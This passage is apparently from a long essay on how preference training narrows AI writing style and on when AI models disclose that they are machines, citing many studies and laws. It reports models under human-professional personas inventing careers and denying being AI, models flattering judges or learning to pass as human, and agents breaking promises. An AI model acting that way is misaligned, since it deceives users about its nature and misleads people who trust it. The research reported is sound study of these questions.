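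Tone may not explain these choices, because several of the published examples compare a chatty reply from a weak model with a direct answer from a stronger one. One user asked an early model how old it was. It said it was 30, and the user understandably preferred a model that said it was an AI.

Cheng and colleagues ran a better test by changing the tone of a single model. They retrained Llama 3 on 500 pairs of replies in which the preferred one sounded less human, then compared it with the original on 500 prompts. Raters preferred the retrained model's reply for 40 per cent of the prompts and the original's for 36 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some raters liked the original for being "friendly", while others found the new replies "less wordy". One wrote, "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry". That rater objected to an apology coming from an AI,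 whereas wordiness is a fault in anyone's writing. The prompts were mostly general questions, and the paper cites research in which people seeking emotional support wanted more empathetic language.

### A taste for the familiar

Judges can also push a model towards stock prose without any thought of machines. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour text that is familiar and predictable. They measure familiarity with a base model, which has learned to predict ordinary text but has had no preference training:

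score = true quality + α × log(probability of the text under the base model)

If α is above zero, judges reward familiarity for its own sake. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had found equally correct. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, so raters considered the more predictable answer more helpful. Some of this preference may reflect real quality, since predictable sentences are often easier to read and the pairs were matched only on correctness.

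A mild taste can narrow a model's output a good deal. Training usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. Among equally good answers, the best strategy under that arrangement is to raise each answer's original probability to the power

γ = 1 + α ÷ β

and rescale the results so that they add up to 100 per cent. Suppose the base model chooses among three equally good plots with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.3, then γ is 3, and cubing the probabilities changes them to 78, 17 and 5 per cent. No judge asked for fewer plots. In one of the paper's examples, a model wrote three stories from the opening "Without a goodbye", and in all three a woman named Elara vanished and left her side of the bed cold.

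Stock words may spread in a similar way. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared a small Llama model before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. When continuing scientific abstracts, the assistant version used "nuanced" more than eighty times as often. Juzek and Ward then recruited people from countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. Participants chose between two research summaries of similar length, one with many more of the words that training had made common. They chose that one 52.4 per cent of the time, almost the same margin as in the invented example above. Few developers would notice so slight a preference in their data, but training applies it repeatedly.

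The exception was "nuanced". When the wordier summary contained that word, people chose it only 46.6 per cent of the time, perhaps because they had come to associate the word with AI. Juzek and Ward hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs to be repeated. They also point out that the people who rate answers and those who complain about "delve" are mostly different people, in different parts of the world.

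*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) suggests that preference training could make whole constructions more frequent too, including "not X but Y", the pattern that first drew suspicion to the Commonwealth prize story. It also attributes the pattern to advertising copy and motivational posts in the training data, where it is common. Neither explanation has much direct evidence yet.

Judges are only part of the cause. Developers usually train a model on example answers before preference training, and this can remove even more variety. In Zhang and colleagues' own test, the variety of one model's poems fell from 45.4 per cent to about 20.8 per cent after training on example answers, then to 10.8 per cent after preference training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traced the loss through two versions of the open model Olmo 3. The version that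 learned from two other models' answers lost 62 per cent of its original variety at that stage and only 4 per cent in preference training. The version trained on a broader mix of examples lost 38 per cent at the example stage and 23 per cent in preference training.

Researchers can sometimes trace a model's habit to specific training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's repeated use of a character named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its later training data. A developer who blamed the judges for this pattern would leave its source in place.

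OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward signal for "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses. The habit then spread to other styles through a feedback loop in training. OpenAI reports in *Where the goblins came from* that it removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and showed the habit too. A single goblin metaphor is harmless and may even be charming, so a judge reading one answer at a time would have had little reason to object.

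### What AI judges reward

Many developers now use AI models as judges, and it isn't obvious what b would be for them. The AI judges in Haverals and Martin's experiment marked down passages labelled as AI-made more heavily than people did. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, found that whether models favour algorithms or human experts depends on how the researcher asks.

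In a mid-2024 experiment, eight language models rated their trust in a human expert and an algorithm on 27 tasks. All eight gave the human higher ratings on average, by between 5 and 31 points out of 100. The models then had to bet $100 on one of the two after seeing ten past predictions from each. One had been right 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, and the human was the better predictor in half the trials. When the task was to predict students' results or criminal reoffending, the models bet on the algorithm about 70 per cent of the time, despite having rated humans as more trustworthy. When both predictors were algorithms, the models showed no consistent preference for either.

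Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments in January 2026 with six newer models, and the pattern partly reversed. Average trust in humans and algorithms was close to equal, and the models rated the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse. They were also much better at betting on whichever predictor had the better record, and their remaining lean towards algorithms could be due to chance. A developer therefore can't learn how a model will judge machine work by asking for its opinion of machines, and a result from one generation of models may not hold for the next. Swapping the labels on the same texts and checking whether the verdicts change is a safer test.

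Hiding the labels doesn't make an AI judge reliable, because a judge that marks text down for an AI label can evidently still favour AI prose. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, assembled 4,729 human judgements about which of two pieces of writing was better. On one set of pairs comparing human and AI writing, GPT-4o agreed with the experts only 7.5 per cent of the time, while the later model o3 agreed 68 per cent of the time. In one example, a model preferred its own version of a scene to the original by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux.

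### Learning from editors

Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to build a better judge of writing from professional writers' edits. The writers had found faults such as clichés and needless explanation in 1,282 AI-written paragraphs and rewritten the passages. The researchers trained the judge, a reward model, to score each edited paragraph above its draft. Since the two paragraphs share their subject and most of their content, they differ mainly in what the editor chose to change.

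The resulting reward model agreed with 74 per cent of the human judgements. It was also used to pick the best of 20 edited versions of a draft. Nine professional writers gave that version an average rank of 1.58, where 1 is best, compared with 2.09 for a randomly chosen edit and 2.26 for the original.

The reward model may have partly learned to detect machine-written text. On the human and AI pairs that GPT-4o got so wrong, the reward model was right 99.8 per cent of the time, but the detector Pangram, which does not measure writing quality, scored 100. Detection is no help on pairs in which people wrote both passages. On those, Pangram did no better than guessing, while the reward model was right 67 per cent of the time, so it had also learned something about prose.

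It predicted ordinary users' preferences poorly, getting chatbot users' votes right only 51 per cent of the time. Those votes may be noisy, and no system in the comparison did much better, but a model trained to please these editors might well fail to please the public.

### Rewarding variety

A choice between two texts can't reveal a habit that appears in one story out of ten, so some newer methods compare many outputs at once. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several, including DivPO, which takes many answers to the same request and keeps good ones that are also rare, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes a simpler remedy, which is to treat two similarly good answers as a tie during training, because a forced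 choice would teach the model to drop one for no good reason.

Narrowing isn't inevitable, either. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models' output is more varied than the human texts it should match, and further training can correct both too much variety and too little.

Users can get some variety without training the model. Zhang and colleagues told models to give five answers along with the probability of each. People then rated how much the two outputs in a pair differed, on a scale from 1 to 4. Stories averaged 3.06, against 2.74 for an ordinary request. Jokes averaged 3.01, against 1.83, but simply asking for five jokes scored 2.93. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found the method about as good as, or worse than, a plain request for many answers.

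A developer who measured only vocabulary could conclude that a model's output wasn't repetitive. When Karouzos and colleagues compared Olmo's stories before and after training, the variety of wording had risen from 0.23 to 0.80, while the variety of meaning had fallen from 0.54 to 0.20. The model was telling much the same story in many different words. An AI judge still preferred the trained model's stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time, and individually they probably were better. *SlopBench* (2026), which samples each model repeatedly to catch recurring phrases, found that every model it tested had more varied language than the human texts used for comparison.

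### Three policies

A developer could train on every rejection it can collect, including complaints, downvotes and comparisons between labelled human and AI work. This supplies the most data, but the data includes readers' penalty for machine origin. Suppose readers prefer a story labelled human to one labelled AI. A reward model trained on the texts without their labels will treat the label's effect as an effect of the wording, so it will penalise whatever distinguishes AI stories from human ones, which could as easily be correct spelling as clichés.

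The likely failure is that the model gets better at passing for a person. Jakesch and colleagues' readers took talk of family as a sign of a human author, so a model might learn to mention a made-up grandmother. A rule against claiming to be human might not catch that. Readers who wanted a human author would still be dissatisfied, and if they found out, they would also object to being deceived.

The developer could instead use only rejections from judges who aren't told the source, but those judges would still guess, so s would still vary from text to text. It would be better to compare only AI outputs and tell the judges so, because a penalty that is the same for every output cancels out. Asking judges to guess the source and then subtracting an estimated penalty could also subtract some real quality. Chen and colleagues found that people tend to credit pictures they love to humans. If liking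 a work causes that belief, a low s is partly the result of a high q.

Even in a perfectly blind comparison, judges choose whatever impresses them in the time available, so a model trained on their choices learns to flatter them. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. General readers in Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's experiment slightly preferred AI passages that trained readers disliked. A model trained only on such choices would produce more of what wins a quick comparison, and the same readers might call that writing slop after reading it for a month.

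The remaining policy combines expert critique with measures taken across many outputs. It seems the best of the three at removing real defects. An editor who strikes out a phrase identifies the fault, and a second editor can check whether the same phrase would be a fault in a human's story. The measures across outputs catch the recurring lighthouses and goblins. But expert work is slow and expensive, and a model can learn to evade each measure, for example by retelling one plot with new names and synonyms.

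A model trained on experts' corrections can also learn to flatter the experts. If a few dozen writers from similar programmes correct every model, the models may all acquire those writers' taste for restraint, and readers will learn to recognise restraint as a sign of machine writing. Something like this may already have happened to the word "nuanced". The writers' taste may also be wrong for the audience, so blind votes from the intended readers are a useful check, though a poor basis for training on their own.

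Developers should keep some judges out of training, whichever policy they choose. Li and colleagues compared 17 training runs on a public preference dataset. The better a run's model ranked unseen answers, the less often two outside reward models scored its writing above the original model's. If scores from the training judges keep rising while scores from the held-out judges fall, the model is probably learning to score well with the training judges rather than to write better.

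## Should a model say that it is a machine, and when?

Even if a developer trains a model to write without clichés, a reader may wonder whether a human is writing to her. Whether someone should tell her that it is a machine depends on what she has asked, what she already assumes and who can tell her.

Disclosure involves four different acts, though people argue about it as if it were a single choice. A model can deny that it is an AI ("No, I'm human"), stay silent about it while booking a table by phone, or volunteer it by opening a chat with "I'm an AI assistant." The fourth act is marking a finished work that somebody else will publish, such as a report that a consultant drafts with a chatbot and sends to a client under her own name.

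| Act | The model | The company deploying it | The user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying it | Can claim to be human | Can instruct the model to claim this | Can lie about who wrote a text |
| Staying silent | Can answer without mentioning it | Can leave out any notice | Can pass the text on without comment |
| Volunteering it | Can mention it in its first message | Can put a notice in the chat window | Can tell the recipient |
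| Marking a finished work | Can add a note or a hidden mark | Can attach a label on its platform | Can describe the AI's part, or delete the model's note |

*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model should say that it is an AI whenever someone directly asks, because a company can leave out a notice telling users this, while a trained habit goes with the model wherever a company uses it. The paper also distinguishes what a system is from the role it plays, so a model may answer yes to "Are you a maths tutor?" but can't truthfully answer yes to "Are you a human?"

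Disclosure is harder in a finished work than in a conversation, because the reader can't ask the model whether it wrote the text, and the model has no information about how its text was used. A consultant who used the text may have kept every word or a single sentence. A developer can build in a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect, but only the consultant knows how much of the thinking was hers.

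### What it costs to announce a machine

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known evidence that disclosure reduces sales. In the experiment, more than 6,200 customers were randomly assigned to receive sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a machine, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7 per cent. Customers were curt with the disclosed chatbot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The loss was smaller among customers who had used AI before, and when the disclosure came later. But late disclosure is a poor remedy, because customers have little use for the information once they have decided whether to buy.

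In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) found that disclosure did much less harm when a Chinese freight platform's chatbot phoned 11,000 truck drivers. Drivers were about 11 per cent less likely to respond when the bot said at the start that it was a machine. Adding interjections and filler words to its speech raised the response rate, and Xu and colleagues report that this improved results even after disclosure. A driver looking for work has more reason to stay on the line than someone who gets a sales call, so the difference between the two experiments may have little to do with changing attitudes to AI.

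People may also mind talking to a machine less when they have chosen to chat. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports on a sales chatbot that introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant, in a trial run by the chatbot's maker. On 20 websites with staffed live chat, 11.26 per cent of visitors who engaged with the bot went on to buy, book or become a sales lead, against 11.20 per cent of those who engaged with the sites' staff. The trial doesn't show whether the introduction reduced sales, bookings or leads, because the bot introduced itself to everyone and the percentages leave out any visitors who saw the words "AI shopping assistant" and decided not to chat.

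None of these newer experiments repeats Luo's with a current chatbot, so it isn't known how many sales a bot making cold calls today would lose by disclosing that it is a bot.

### Cooperating with a known machine

Researchers also study disclosure with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) uses a version in which each player earns 30 points if both cooperate and 17 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns nothing and the other earns 37. Each player therefore earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both refuse.

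In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), 698 people played at least 50 rounds of a cooperation game with a human or a bot. About half of each group were told the truth about their partner and the rest were told the opposite, which separates the effect of how the partner played from the effect of the label. People cooperated slightly more with bots (46 per cent of the time) than with humans (41 per cent). But they cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a bot, and labelling the bots honestly reduced cooperation with them by about ten percentage points, which removed their advantage. Telling another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot as a human made no difference.

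The penalty is harder to find in newer experiments, where players can talk to the machine first. Anwar and Georgalos's 234 participants knew when they were playing with an AI, a chatbot based on GPT-5.2. They cooperated with it in 49 per cent of rounds when they couldn't talk to it and in 84 per cent when they could chat once before each game. When they could chat before every round, they cooperated about eight percentage points more with the AI than with another person, a difference of borderline statistical significance. However, the AI nearly always began by cooperating and rarely let its partner down first. This may have hidden a label penalty, which Anwar and Georgalos can't rule out because no participant was given a false description of their partner.

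In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people exchange messages and play with other people or with openly labelled AI agents. People cooperated about as often with agents that balanced their own interests against the pair's as they did with other people. They cooperated less with selfish agents and with agents that always cooperated, and some players seem to have exploited the latter. The pattern was the same when nobody told the players what their partners were. But the agents that did best sometimes broke their promises, which makes them a poor model for an assistant, since disclosing that it is a machine does little good if it then lies about what it will do.

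### When people already know

Telling people that they are talking to a machine changes very little if they already know it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no disclosure and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent AI label. The label gave people little new information, since at least 98 per cent of every group knew they had talked to an AI. Almost 30 per cent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

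A third group saw the same label along with the bot's instructions, which told it what to argue for and directed it to hide that it was trying to persuade. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the bot and favoured stronger penalties for it. The experiment can't show which part of the notice mattered. It may have been the instruction to hide the bot's aim, which most honest campaigns would have no reason to give.

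A notice about purpose can also fail. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a shopping experiment where some people saw a warning that the chatbot was promoting certain products. When the researchers later explained the manipulation in full, sales fell by 5 percentage points among people who had seen the warning, almost exactly as much as among those who hadn't. The paper concludes that disclosure modelled on today's online shopping labels isn't enough. Shoppers evidently learned much less from the warning than from the full explanation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, by contrast, had shown people the bot's actual instructions.

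### What models answer when people ask

Disclosure on request works only if people ask and models answer truthfully, and neither happens reliably. *RealityTest* (2026), an audit by the UK's AI Security Institute, asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31 per cent of replies were direct questions. Others tested the speaker indirectly, with questions such as "Are you married?" or "Can we video call?" People were less direct in dating scenarios, probably because asking could offend a human match.

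The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models, each playing a role such as a bank's customer service agent, with no instructions about disclosure. The share of answers in which a model clearly said it was an AI ranged from 8 to 92 per cent. Models from the same company could differ widely, with GPT-4o at 13 per cent and GPT-5.1 at 86. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model. The researchers counted evasive answers as failures, along with outright lies, so a low score doesn't mean a model usually claimed to be human.

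When the instructions included "Never say you are AI", the best performers' disclosure rates fell to between 3 and 27 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was an AI nearly 90 per cent of the time with no assigned role, but less than 5 per cent of the time with that instruction. Newer models may do better, but a company that buys access to a model can add such an instruction in seconds.

*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested whether models say they are AI when nobody asks them directly. Sixteen models answered questions about their expertise, such as "How did you acquire your knowledge?" When given no role, or the role of an AI assistant, they acknowledged being an AI in at least 99.8 per cent of answers. When their instructions described them as experienced human professionals, the figure fell to 36.2 per cent. On the first question, models in the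 neurosurgeon role acknowledged it 3.8 per cent of the time, and those in the financial advisor role 35.4 per cent. One model in the neurosurgeon role described its medical school, six-year residency and thousands of operations over 25 years.

These answers are worse than silence, even if they aren't strictly denials, because they give a patient a false reason to trust the advice. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the instructions raised the neurosurgeons' rate from 22.7 to 66.6 per cent, while a general instruction to put honesty first raised it only to 26.2. The models seem not to have applied the general instruction to their invented careers.

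### What laboratories and laws require

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic also uses in training, describes how the company wants its model to behave. Its rule on identity, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, is that Claude must never deceive people into thinking they are talking with a person, and must never deny being an AI to someone who "sincerely wants to know". The word "sincerely" leaves room for fiction. If a user asks for a scene with a human detective, the detective doesn't have to admit to being an AI when a suspect calls him a robot. The rule forbids denial but doesn't require the model to volunteer that it is an AI, so some of Opus 4.6's evasive answers may have complied with its wording, though they would still leave a worried caller unsure whether they were talking to a machine.

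OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 is a good reason to test each model separately instead of relying on any company's published framework.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Most of the article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). As ERA Portal Austria (2026) summarises the other main duties, providers must mark AI output in a form that machines can read, and people who use AI professionally must label deepfakes (realistic fake pictures, sound or video) and AI text on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has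 reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Digital Omnibus, an amendment passed in 2026, postponed the duty to add machine-readable marks until 2 December, so it has only just taken effect. A voluntary code of practice, published in June, explains how to comply with the rules on finished works. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes the standard "AI-generated" icons that the European Commission has proposed. The law firm Ropes & Gray puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

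China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, also require platforms to check for AI content. A platform must label a file as AI-made if its metadata identify it as such, and as suspected AI content if the platform only detects signs of AI.

California's BOT Act, in force since 2019, forbids using an undisclosed bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A newer state law, SB 243, requires companion chatbots to disclose clearly that they are AI if a reasonable person could take them for human.

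### Consent and trust

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people who deal with a machine should decide whether it may hide what it is. A machine can't ask permission to pass as human without giving itself away, so people would have to agree in advance to let machines deceive them in certain situations. They compare this with orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen, though they accept that hidden bots raise harder ethical questions. Unlike a juror, who knows that the screen hides the performer, a caller who takes a bot for a person doesn't know that anything is hidden.

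Disclosure also gives people information they may reasonably value, as the recipient of a condolence letter does. And it can help human authors, provided that most machine work carries a label. Suppose that AI wrote 50 of 100 essays:

| AI essays with a label | Essays without a label | Of those, by humans | Chance that an unlabelled essay is human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 10 | 90 | 50 | 56% |
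| 40 | 60 | 50 | 83% |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 100% |

A few labels barely help the human writers. With 40 labels, the lack of a label is fairly good evidence that a human wrote the essay, but a reader who assumes that every unlabelled essay is human will be wrong about ten of them.

### The case against labelling everything

Disclosure can lead people to ignore good advice, and a patient who would have followed the same advice from a person may suffer worse health as a result. This harm seems small when people already know they are talking to a machine, and large mainly when the machine succeeded because they mistook it for a person. The risk is also a reason to show the patient how accurate the program has been, so that she can make the decision that hiding the program would take away from her.

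A disclosure rule can also punish honest users, since people who admit to using AI are trusted less than those who say nothing. Compulsory disclosure would remove that disadvantage only if people who broke the rule were caught, and detectors can't be relied on to catch them. A rule that treats a spelling check like a machine-written essay would also burden people whose use of the software makes little difference to the content.

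Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave 727 people imaginary cases of AI-assisted writing and asked whether the writer needed to disclose the use of AI. Readers said yes more often than writers did. People were also more likely to call disclosure necessary when the AI supplied something the writer couldn't have produced alone, or when much of its text went directly into the final version. The writer's effort made no significant difference, and neither, on average, did the purpose of the text (to entertain, to teach or to let readers judge the writer).

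When the AI had taken the lead in writing a text, readers were more likely to want disclosure, but writers were less likely to think it necessary. If people act in line with their answers, writers will tend to omit voluntary labels where readers most want them. However, the answers concern imaginary cases, and Fang and colleagues did not test what writers would do when writing under their own names.

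### Wording a label

Readers can also take a label as a sign that a text is unreliable, partly because, as Altay and Gilardi suggest, they assume that nobody checked it. A label could correct that assumption by describing the work, for example "An AI drafted this report from the council's minutes, and a reporter checked every figure" instead of just "AI-generated". This might not restore readers' trust, since mentioning a human check didn't prevent the loss of trust in Schilke and Reimann's experiments. But readers who still distrusted the report would be reacting to how it was made.

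Vague labels may be the worst choice. *The paradox of AI content labeling* (Gong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 760 people, using simulated posts from the video platforms Bilibili and TikTok. Labels that said only that AI was suspected made people more likely to avoid a post than clear labels or no label did. The word "suspected", which China's rules use, may be accurate, but it leaves viewers with a doubt they can't easily settle. A platform that can't say more might do better to explain why it suspects AI, or to check further before labelling the post.

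In a live chat, a model should say "I'm an AI" without being asked if a person might otherwise believe they are talking to a human. That is enough to identify it, but if the model is also selling something, the customer needs to know whose interests it serves. Saying "I'm an AI, and this shop has told me to recommend its own brands" would be more useful than repeating every few minutes that it is an AI.

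A model that helps someone write a personal letter has less reason to insert a notice, because the sender knows what he contributed and can tell the recipient. The model can help him write a sentence that does this, perhaps saying that the memories are his and that an AI helped put them in order. If he instead asks it to add "I wrote every word of this myself", the model should decline to write that sentence, because it would be helping him deny the machine's part in the letter.
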